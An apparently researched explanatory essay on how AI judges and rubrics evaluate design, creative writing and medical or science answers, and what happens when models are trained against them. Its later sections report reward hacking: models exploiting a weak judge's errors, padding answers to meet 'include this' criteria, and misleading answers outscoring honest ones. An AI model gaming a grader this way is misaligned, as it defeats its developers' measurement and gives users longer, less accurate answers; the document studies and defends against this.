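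Deng and colleagues also had professional designers rate 1,395 web pages from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, such as colour, layout and typography. Three designers rated each page. The designers' agreement was only 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, and the average of three ratings had a reliability of 0.64. Rankings by seven leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, correlated with the designers' average at 0.50 to 0.57.

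Even a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with the designers' average at only about 0.80, the square root of 0.64. We would expect one more designer's ratings to correlate with that average at about 0.49, the square root of 0.37 × 0.64. By this rough calculation, the models rank pages about as well as a single designer does.

Their scores are less useful for deciding whether a page is good enough. GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested separately as a judge, scored pages an average of 0.81 points higher than the designers did. A clinic that accepted any page with a score of 4 would often accept one that designers would rate closer to 3. Adjusting the scores to match the designers' scale removed this bias, but the typical error was still 0.61 points.

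The models also overlook particular flaws. Deng and colleagues added noticeable faults to some pages, such as problems with spacing or typography. Qwen3.8-Max gave 86.4% of the damaged pages the same overall score as the originals. When given both versions side by side, it picked out the damaged one about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so about 91% of the time, but it correctly identified every affected aspect and location in only 24.7% of cases.

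All these ratings come from professional designers, whose taste may differ from the patients' at the clinic. *DesignPref* (2025) notes that earlier automatic judges were built to apply a universal standard of good design, whereas other research tries to predict what a particular person will like. For a page that thousands of patients will use, an average preference is probably more useful than an individual one, but the average should be taken from patients rather than designers.

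### Simulation in engineering

Physical designs often have limits that a program can check precisely. Suppose the clinic also needs a portable ramp for its entrance step that weighs at most 15 kg and can carry 300 kg. A program can calculate the weight from the drawing. A simulation can divide the ramp into thousands of small pieces and calculate the stress on each one under the load. If the weight is at most 15 kg and the stresses stay well below what the metal can bear, the ramp meets both limits, as long as the engineer has entered the right material and tested the load in the worst position.

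But the clinic's door opens outwards, and the ramp leads straight up to it. A patient in a wheelchair would have to roll back down to open the door. The clinic needed a level platform at the top or a different door. A simulation of the ramp can't show this because the brief didn't mention the door.

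## What can be checked in creative writing?

A story rarely has to meet a definite requirement. One request in the Reddit collection that Fein and colleagues assembled comes close, asking for a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In one reply, a woman parts velvet curtains and sings to thunderous applause, then reaches for the shampoo and washes her hair. In another, Satan finally defeats God and smears God's blood over the walls of a room in an asylum. Both have a twist and meet the limit, at 50 and 48 words respectively. Reddit users preferred the first, although it switches between past and present tense, which a strict grammar check would mark down.

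### Length, metre and stock phrases

A program can check several formal features of a story or poem, but a dull piece can pass any of these checks and a good one can fail.

| Check | What the program does | Dull work that passes | Good work that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Counts the words | A padded anecdote | A 52-word story that needs its last two words |
| Metre | Looks up the stresses of each word | Doggerel | "To be, or not to be, that is the question", which has an extra syllable |
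| Rhyme | Compares sounds from the last stressed vowel on | Doggerel | Shakespeare's "proved" and "loved", which no longer rhyme |
| Required elements | Searches for "lighthouse" | A story that mentions one in passing | A story about a lamp turning above the rocks that never uses the word |
| Copied passages | Searches for long runs of words found elsewhere | An original account of a dull bus journey | A story whose characters sing a hymn |
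| Stock phrases | Compares the text with a list | The same bus journey | A parody of romantic fiction |

This invented couplet passes both verse checks:

> The cat went out to walk along the street,
> and then it stopped and sat upon its feet.

A piece can be well written and still fail some of these checks because it doesn't meet the request. In a competition with a 50-word limit, for example, a 52-word story loses, however good it is. Checking metre is less certain than counting words, because the stress on a word such as "record" depends on whether it is a noun or a verb, and "fire" can have one syllable or two.

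A list of stock phrases catches only wording that somebody has already noticed. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) complain of clichéd similes in one model's stories, such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". A reader may recognise this kind of simile at once, but the exact phrase is unlikely to be on any list.

### Copying and sameness

The Creativity Index is a more elaborate check for borrowed wording. For a chosen length $L$, a program finds every run of at least $L$ words in the story that also occurs in a huge collection of web text. The share of the story's words outside those runs is $U_L$. In the version used by Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, the index is

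$$CI = \sum_{L=5}^{12} U_L$$

Suppose a 500-word story copies one 20-word sentence from a web page and shares no other run of five words with the collection. Each $U_L$ is then 480/500, or 0.96, and the index is 7.68 out of 8. A story with a plagiarised plot would score the full 8 if it shared no run of five words with the collection.

Other measures look for repeated grammar. A program labels each word by its part of speech and searches for common patterns, such as article, noun, verb, article, adjective, noun ("the dog chased a small cat"). In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), Lu, Liu and colleagues found at least one common pattern in 96.7% of plots written by language models and 77.3% of plots written by people. They also calculated the Creativity Index, averaging over phrase lengths instead of adding them up, and got 0.53 for the models and 0.72 for people. But the choice of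 lengths could double the gap between two sets of texts.

Lu and colleagues labelled all the human plots creative and all the machine plots uncreative, so their results show that these measures can help tell machine writing from human writing, but not whether they can tell good stories from dull ones. Tutone and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate 200 short stories, half by Reddit users and half by five language models. The index's correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was 0.07, and most of the other formal measures' correlations with readers' ratings were also between −0.2 and 0.2. Perplexity, a common stand-in for surprise, is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to a text's words. Readers gave slightly lower ratings to stories with high perplexity, perhaps because unpredictable wording can make a story hard to follow.

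Sameness is a property of a set of stories, so no check of a single story can reveal it. Suppose a model writes ten stories about a lighthouse, and in eight of them the keeper finds a letter from his dead wife. Each might please somebody who reads only that one. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, define diversity as the expected difference between two answers to the same request. For $n$ stories, a program can estimate it by averaging over all the pairs:

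$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $d$ is the difference between stories $y_i$ and $y_j$. If $d$ is based on shared words, ten retellings of the letter plot in different words will look diverse. Researchers therefore often compare embeddings (lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text's meaning) or use a language model to judge how different the stories are.

Raising diversity can easily lower quality. Chen and colleagues searched for sets of ten standing instructions that made small models answer in different ways, then picked one instruction at random for each answer. Across four collections of creative tasks, including some mathematics, the judge's average diversity score rose from 1.92 to 3.43 out of 5, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. A rival method that asks for several answers at once scored highest for novelty but only 2.35 for quality. Novelty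 here means distance from the model's usual answers, so a nonsensical answer can score highly.

### Fourteen questions for experts

The Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which Chakrabarty and colleagues published in 2024, uses expert judgments instead of word counts. It adapts a 1966 psychological test of creative thinking into 14 yes-or-no questions about a story's qualities, such as originality of form and flexibility of perspective. Three experts answered every question for each of 48 stories and explained their answers, giving 2,016 verdicts in total.

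Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, used 720 of the verdicts, covering the five questions they considered most subjective. Their published accuracy figures imply that the experts answered yes about 30% of the time, passing a story on one or two of the five questions on average. A judge that always answered no would therefore agree with the experts about 70% of the time.

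Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-5 each story and question, with one example of a verdict by the same expert. Its verdicts correlated with the experts' at only 0.24, and it found 26% of the cases in which an expert had answered yes. In their results, 57% of its yes verdicts were right, although they say these were almost always wrong.

They also trained much smaller models to predict a particular expert's answers, which reached correlations of 0.52 to 0.61. This suggests that some of the disagreement between experts is consistent enough to learn. But the improvement may be partly an artefact, because the method gives the model a score that the researchers define using the expert's written explanation, and an explanation can easily reveal the verdict. Models given only the story, the question and the expert's identity did much worse, with a kappa of 0.11 to 0.17 compared with 0.36 to 0.43.

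### Do model judges agree with readers?

Tutone and colleagues had an openly available language model rate the same 200 stories as their readers, on creativity and ten related dimensions. Neither the readers nor the model knew who had written a story. For the stories by people, the researchers compared the two sets of ratings using Kendall's rank correlation. In its simplest form this is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

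where $C$ is the number of pairs of stories that the readers and the judge put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.31 would mean the same order in about 65% of pairs, and 0.01 would be no better than tossing a coin. (The researchers used a version that also adjusts for ties.) The table gives three of the 11 dimensions, with average ratings out of 5.

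| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories | Rank correlation, human stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |

Elaboration, meaning the amount of detail, was the only dimension with a correlation above 0.30. It was also the dimension most closely related to the judge's own creativity ratings, which were unrelated to its surprise ratings. Readers' creativity ratings depended much more on surprise, novelty and originality.

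The judge's high scores explain part of this result. If it gave only whole-number scores, an average of 4.90 means that at least 90 of the 100 human stories got the top score for creativity. Most pairs of stories therefore tied, and the correlation of 0.23 depends on the ten or fewer stories that scored lower. A judge that compared stories side by side might have distinguished between them better. Readers' ratings are also noisy, which limits how well any judge can match them.

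Tutone and colleagues also conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards machine-written stories. It rated them 0.40 points higher than the human ones, averaged over the 11 dimensions. But readers also rated them higher on ten of the 11, by 0.14 points on average, though most of those differences could be chance. The human stories were a random sample from a Reddit forum, so some of the machine's stories may have been better, and the bias is only the amount by which the judge's gap exceeds the readers'.

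Two other 2026 studies are more favourable to AI judges. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, while people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the judge because the researchers matched it against the people's combined verdict, which is steadier than any one person's. Many of the verdicts concerned variety of genre, tone and style. People agreed with one another most on the quality of the stories, and there the judge's agreement with them was slightly lower than their own.

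The other study, *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), used 139 ideas for unusual uses of everyday objects. A judge's ratings correlated with the average of two people's ratings at 0.57 to 0.64, while the two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.67 to 0.84. Judging a new use for a brick is much simpler than judging a story, so these correlations may not hold for stories.

An AI judge may give different verdicts on the same text. When Lu and colleagues had a model judge the same text three times, its verdicts were consistent only 40% of the time.

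### Why agreement between judges isn't enough

Chen and colleagues used one language model to judge quality while they searched for instructions, and a different one for their main comparison of the final answers. Using a second model guards against instructions that merely suit the first. But high ratings from both models don't show that readers would like the stories.

The judges may make the same mistakes. If both favour detail and overlook surprise, as Tutone and colleagues' judge did, they will agree that a long, predictable story is good, even if it bores readers. The AI reviewers in Baumann and colleagues' study of conference papers also agreed with one another far more than with people.

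Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because judges that contradict one another can't all be right. Only a comparison with readers' judgments could show that agreeing judges are right. Chen and colleagues rely mainly on automatic measures and list such a comparison as future work.

### Machine prose against expert prose

Li and colleagues tested AI judges on writing by professionals. They took well-regarded computer-science papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length from the rest of the paper. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. The judges compared each original with its replacement in both orders and chose the replacement 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

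Using a rubric made matters worse. The researchers had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each missing section, and the replacement won every time under these rubrics. The rubrics were mostly long lists of the paper's claims, methods and results, so an introduction that tried to summarise the entire paper met most of the items, while one whose author had deliberately saved the details for later lost points.

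The judges were wrong only if the published section was better than its replacement. Li and colleagues assume it was because an expert wrote it, but many scientists write clumsy introductions. They don't report a test in which people compared the originals with the replacements. Judges also don't always prefer machine writing. In Lu and colleagues' study, a judge given more detailed instructions scored the human plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and the machine plots 2.02.

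Li and colleagues then revised the rubrics until the experts' writing scored higher than the machine's. They gave one model, the optimiser, the instructions for writing rubrics, the average gap between the experts' scores and the machine's, and the examples in which the machine had scored higher. The optimiser proposed new instructions intended to widen the gap in the experts' favour. The researchers repeated this for seven rounds on sections from eight papers and tested the results on five others. On those five, the average gap went from 4.2 points in the machine's favour to a peak of 2.76 in the experts' favour. The new rubrics gave more credit for keeping to the section's purpose and selecting details, and less for covering everything.

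A rubric could widen the gap by rewarding anything that distinguishes the two texts, including habits unrelated to quality. The researchers told the optimiser to use "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and some evidence suggests it did. With the revised rubrics, the human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for papers classed as well written, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones, as we would expect if the rubrics measured quality. But even the poorly written papers beat GPT-5.6, which could mean that the rubrics also reward something typical of human writing.

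A good rubric also needs a capable grader. When a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, applied the revised rubrics for stories and encyclopedia articles, it still ranked another model's writing above the human originals.

### Training a writer on the revised rubrics

Li and colleagues next used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B to write sections of papers, continuations of stories, and sections of Wikipedia articles. A much larger Qwen model scored the model's attempts during training, and GPT-5.6 scored the final results. In the scores below, the human original is set at 10.

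| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model | People preferring the trained model to the untrained one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 16 of 18 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) | 19 of 20 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) | not tested |

When Meta first published the work in September 2026, one of its authors, Jason Weston, claimed on X to have solved the problem of AI slop (fluent but low-quality machine text). Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the claim is based on 38 human judgements. The results are too lopsided for chance to explain, but the researchers made the judgements themselves, using their own papers for the first 18. They didn't know which text was which, but they knew what kind of writing their rubrics favoured and may have recognised it. In these judgements,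 they also compared the trained model's writing only with the untrained model's, not with Claude's or the human authors'.

The Wikipedia result shows how much performance depends on the task. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the judge used in training, which may have been too weak. Missing knowledge may also explain it, because the model had to write from only a title and a heading, and better taste can't supply facts that a small model doesn't know.

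For the papers, the researchers repeated the cycle, revising the rubrics again after the first round of training to find faults that remained in the trained model. The trained model scored 7.0 on this second set of rubrics, although it would have scored 10.4 before training. Training had removed some faults and introduced others. A second round of training brought the score back to 10.4. The researchers then made a third set, which they used only for testing, and ranked each model by its lowest score across the three sets.

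Eight of the ten models in the final comparison beat the human originals on the second set of rubrics, and GPT-5.6 scored 11.5. The optimiser had designed that set around one model's faults, which the other models presumably didn't have. A rubric made this way can be a poor measure of writing in general even if it tests that one model well.

The judge missed some changes that a program can measure exactly. The average sentence in the stories grew from 13.4 words before training to 27.1 afterwards, compared with 17.1 in the human originals. The average number of paragraphs fell from 5.1 to 3.6, compared with 6.9 in the originals. Sentence length is weak evidence of a story's quality, but measuring it here exposed a side effect of training. When the researchers multiplied the judge's score by a simple measure of how closely the story's surface features matched those of the human original, the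 average sentence shortened to 19.7 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

Slop therefore includes faults that need different checks. A program can count semicolons and measure paragraphs. Recognising an introduction that retells the whole paper requires a reader who knows what introductions are for, and recognising a borrowed mood or a lifeless simile requires a reader with good judgement of prose.

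### Progress, or one taste?

The argument for learned judges is that they outperform models not trained for judging. Fein and colleagues' best trained models matched Reddit users' choices 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge they tried. Careful data preparation helped as much as model size. The preferred story was the longer one 65% of the time before Fein and colleagues balanced the pairs by length. A small model trained without that step matched users' choices only 70% of the time and usually chose the longer story.

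Experts' edits are another source of training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who created the Torrance writing test, later trained models of writing quality on edits and labels from experienced writers. In 66% of comparisons, experts preferred the version such a model selected. That rose to 72% when the model scored the two versions far apart. An editor can fix a tired simile without deciding whether the plot works, and Fein and colleagues consider edits better suited to improving style than to judging an entire story.

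The objection is that each judge learns the taste of the people who supplied its examples. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from their collection and noticed that the winners often had a twist, a punchline or wordplay. Readers on a popular forum may reward these in a 550-word story, while a reader of quiet literary fiction could want the opposite. Li and colleagues revised their story rubrics using out-of-copyright books by writers such as Pulitzer and Nobel prizewinners. Their model wrote longer sentences and used semicolons more often, which might be an exaggerated imitation of older prose.

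A model that has learned readers' preferences may also fail to predict them for new writing. Fein and colleagues had two GPT models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their trained judge to pick the best and worst in each set. These pairs should have been the easiest to judge, but the 46 people who compared them preferred the judge's top choice only 56.4% of the time. The stories may have been too similar for readers to have a clear preference, or the judge may have learned little beyond what Reddit users like in stories by people.

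One remedy is to train a separate judge for each reader or group of readers, as Kumar and colleagues tried with individual experts. Another is to state whose preferences a judge predicts. A magazine that publishes very short comic stories could make good use of a judge trained on Reddit votes, as long as its editors also read many of the stories together. The judge scores only one or two stories at a time, so it could give high marks to every story that ends, like the singer's, with an ordinary bathroom, even though the ending would no longer surprise a subscriber by the third story.

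## What happens when a model is trained to pass a rubric?

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on answers that were not optimized to pass that judge. Training a model to pass the judge makes the kinds of answers the judge accepts more common, including those it accepts by mistake.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers to hard medical questions are good, and another 4% are bad but have some feature that makes the judge accept them. The judge accepts the good answers too and rejects the other 95%, which are also bad, so it judges 96% of the answers correctly. But only one in five of the answers it accepts is good. If training continues until the model writes only accepted answers, and the mix stays the same, 80% of its answers will be bad and the judge will be right only 20% of the time. The share of bad answers will be even higher if they are easier to learn than the good ones.

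Even a perfectly accurate judge wouldn't solve this if the rubric is incomplete. A chatbot that lists the warning signs of a serious fever will usually get the dose of paracetamol right too, because both depend on medical knowledge. So when a model hasn't been trained on the rubric, listing the warning signs is some evidence that it will get the dose right. If training rewards only the warning signs, a model can learn to list them without learning anything about doses, and meeting that criterion is no longer evidence about the rest of the answer.

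### Gains from rubrics and checklists

Training on rubrics can still work well. Gunjal and colleagues used their medical and science rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and in the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, the benchmark with physicians' rubrics, than a model trained on the same judge's ratings without a rubric. It scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%.

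GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well there too. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but it is more reliable evidence because those questions have an answer key.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
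|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. Much of a rubric's value may therefore come from telling the judge what a good answer contains. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the best automatically generated ones. In a separate comparison, removing every criterion that described a fault left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at predicting which faults will matter.

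*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small model using checklists of yes-or-no questions for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. A larger model looked at answers of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail, and turned these into checklist items. It then graded two answers to each request against the checklist, with a program helping on items that could be checked exactly. The researchers trained the small model to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

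The model improved on all five benchmarks, which no rival method achieved. On FollowBench, it met every requirement of a request 75.3% of the time, up from 71.4%, and on InFoBench its score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with Skywork, a reward model trained to predict people's preferences, produced a much larger gain on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, but made the model worse on FollowBench.

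Skywork was also better than the checklists at picking the preferred answer from ready-made pairs. On reasoning questions, it chose correctly 98.1% of the time and the checklists 88.5%. A judge's accuracy on existing answers therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will train a model.

All the answer pairs in this method came from the model before training, so it had no chance to try a new trick, get rewarded for it and try again. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. To address this, the researchers gave every checklist an item requiring a direct response.

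Rubrics can also supplement checks that use an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which training on rewards from both worked better than training on rewards from either alone.

### When the judge makes mistakes

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), an experiment from the company Scale AI, examines how training on rubrics goes wrong and tries to separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. Three of its researchers had earlier worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

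The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, all with automatically written rubrics. In each field, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger but more expensive model, judged another. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to 300 test questions in each field but had no influence on training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

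Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. They then calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the judge newly credits it, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the share is 40%.

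| Field | Training judge | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The starting levels aren't evidence of reward hacking, because an inconsistent judge will credit some criteria by accident at every check. Part of the rise could also occur without reward hacking, because accidental credits make up more of what remains as real improvement slows. But with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical model's score also declined on HealthBench, which played no part in training. It rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, even though the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score finished at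 0.316.

The model trained with the weaker judge lost about a fifth of its gain but still finished well ahead of where it started. When the researchers repeated the medical run with larger models, of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the panel's rejections rose by about the same amount.

The two judges seem to differ only modestly on ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both with human experts, using other rubrics and answers by GPT-4 models. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini scored a macro F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. But in training, by the panel's standard, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B.

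The same comparison also limits how far the panel can be trusted. Its unanimous rejections matched the experts' verdicts with a macro F1 of 80.5, barely better than GPT-OSS-120B alone, so the panel may have rejected some deserved credits in the runs that used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

Language models sorted the 53,447 rejected credits into three kinds of error. The examples below are invented and use the question about a two-year-old's fever.

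| Judge's error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Advises fluids and explains why | Advises fluids |
| Accepts something unstated | 34.6% | States that paracetamol doesn't treat the infection | States that paracetamol eases discomfort |
| Accepts something related | 29.4% | Names signs that call for urgent help | Advises watching the child closely |

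These proportions barely changed during training or between judges. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to basic limits of grading with rubrics, but the wording of the criteria may be partly responsible. A developer could prevent many errors in the top row by splitting "advises fluids and explains why" into two criteria.

### When the rubric leaves things out

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

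| Dimension | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers could earn more points because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a particular format. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults, and the rest fitted neither group. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

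This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a physician can list the facts an answer about fever should contain but not every false statement it might include.

The comparison without the rubric still used criteria. Its instructions named the five separate dimensions in the table, emphasized factual correctness, and based the scale on the number of false claims, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. An answer three times as long will usually contain more false claims even if the proportion is the same. In the researchers' analysis, answers that met more of the "include this" criteria had more false claims, but there was almost no relationship with the proportion that were false. The count matters because accurate sentences don't help a parent who follows one wrong dose, but the lower rating doesn't show that each of the model's claims had become more likely to be false.

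The trained model's overall rating fell much less, by 0.24 points, when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where physicians put 22.5% of the weight on avoiding faults. This fits the idea that unbalanced rubrics cause the drop, but the questions were also different, and the model had trained on the other set.

Nobody rebalanced the rubric and retrained to see whether the faults went away, so the evidence about the cause is correlational. Each combination of field and judge also had just one training run, and another could have gone differently. Most importantly, models made all the comparisons of overall quality, and human readers might have been more or less forgiving of long answers.

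### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy, and in these experiments it wrongly credited far fewer criteria. It also reduced the drop in overall quality in medicine, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in an analysis using GPT-5.4 alone, and in science, from 1.65 to 0.31. The improvement in overall quality is less obvious, since a better judge applies the same incomplete rubric. Perhaps a model pads its answers less when vague statements don't earn credit.

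Developers can also stop before the damage is done. The difficulty is knowing when, because the training judge's scores keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the model's own probabilities. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how probable those answers were with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})$$

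Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The difference is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the difference peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. It requires no outside judge, but it can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out, because the rubric defines the answers being compared.

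When the untrained model could see the medical rubric, the panel gave it a score of 0.75. When it couldn't see the rubric, its score never rose above about 0.38 during training with the weaker judge. This suggests that the model could already meet most of the criteria before training when told what they were, and had mainly failed to work out what each question called for.

### Leaving out criteria at random

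In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. They ignored the same criteria for every answer to a question so that the scores stayed comparable. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to separate test questions. Claude would have been an expensive training judge because it costs about 20 times as much to use.

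Randomly leaving out criteria adds noise to the reward but doesn't change which answers score higher on average. The noise is greatest for answers whose lead depends on one criterion. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, the expected lead is 2 points for both, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation of why the method works.

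The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model. HealthBench-Hard is a difficult part of HealthBench, and ResearchQA is the benchmark with rubrics based on survey articles.

| Test | Criteria left out | Best score during training | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | about half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
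| ResearchQA | about half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Randomly omitting criteria reduced the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given a score of 67.5%, ten points higher than the average late in training with half the criteria omitted. Random omission is therefore most useful when nobody can tell where to stop. It also can't add criteria that the rubric never contained.

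Some criteria repeat others in different words, so omitting one may leave its near-copy in place. If a requirement appears three times and each copy has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues left out similarly worded criteria as a group, which improved the results further at every model size. But giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a late average of 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard. This may be because the extra weight fell on criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

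### Revising the rubric and looking for errors

Another option is to revise the rubric during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* and *DR Tulu*, which argue that the rubric should change because new faults appear as the model changes. The first finds new criteria by comparing pairs of answers.

In Meta's work on scientific writing, a second set of rubrics exposed faults that training on the first had introduced, which is some evidence that revising rubrics can help. But revision works only if a person or model detects the new fault. If the model that revises the rubric is as biased toward long answers as the judge is, it probably won't correct for length.

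A simpler approach is to add fixed penalties for known tricks. Yang and colleagues describe earlier instruction-following research that did this, and the extra item in Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists served a similar purpose. But people have to discover each trick and write a criterion for it.

A critic model could avoid the need for a complete list of faults. It would read each answer, pick out the claim most likely to be wrong and pass it to a separate check. For the fever answer, it might pick out "paracetamol every hour", which the check would compare with a medical reference. This method suits errors that are hard to predict but easy to confirm. The separate check is essential because a critic rewarded for finding errors could learn to invent them, and a model trained against that critic might learn to avoid definite claims.

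### Testing rubrics before training

Developers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before they train a model on it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 169 tasks that call for a firm conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. Each task comes with a list of claims that an honest answer may and may not make. Eleven language models wrote rubrics without seeing those lists. Another model then wrote a misleading answer for each rubric, and the rubric failed if that answer made claims the list ruled out but scored at least as well as an honest one.

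One question asked for a precise probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, though the evidence included no trials of preventing infection. One rubric gave full marks on that point for "0.0%", which mistakes a lack of evidence for evidence that the drug doesn't work. A misleading answer scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one scored 36. Training a model on these scores would have taught it to make the same mistake, even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

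On 150 of the tasks, failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On a set of 45 especially hard tasks, the lowest failure rate for any model's rubrics was 36%. Rubrics based on the lists of permitted and forbidden claims never failed on the hard tasks, but someone had to work out the honest answer beforehand. Telling the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. The failure rate for Claude Sonnet 5's rubrics on the hard tasks fell from 67% to 49%, and smaller improvements for two other models could be chance.

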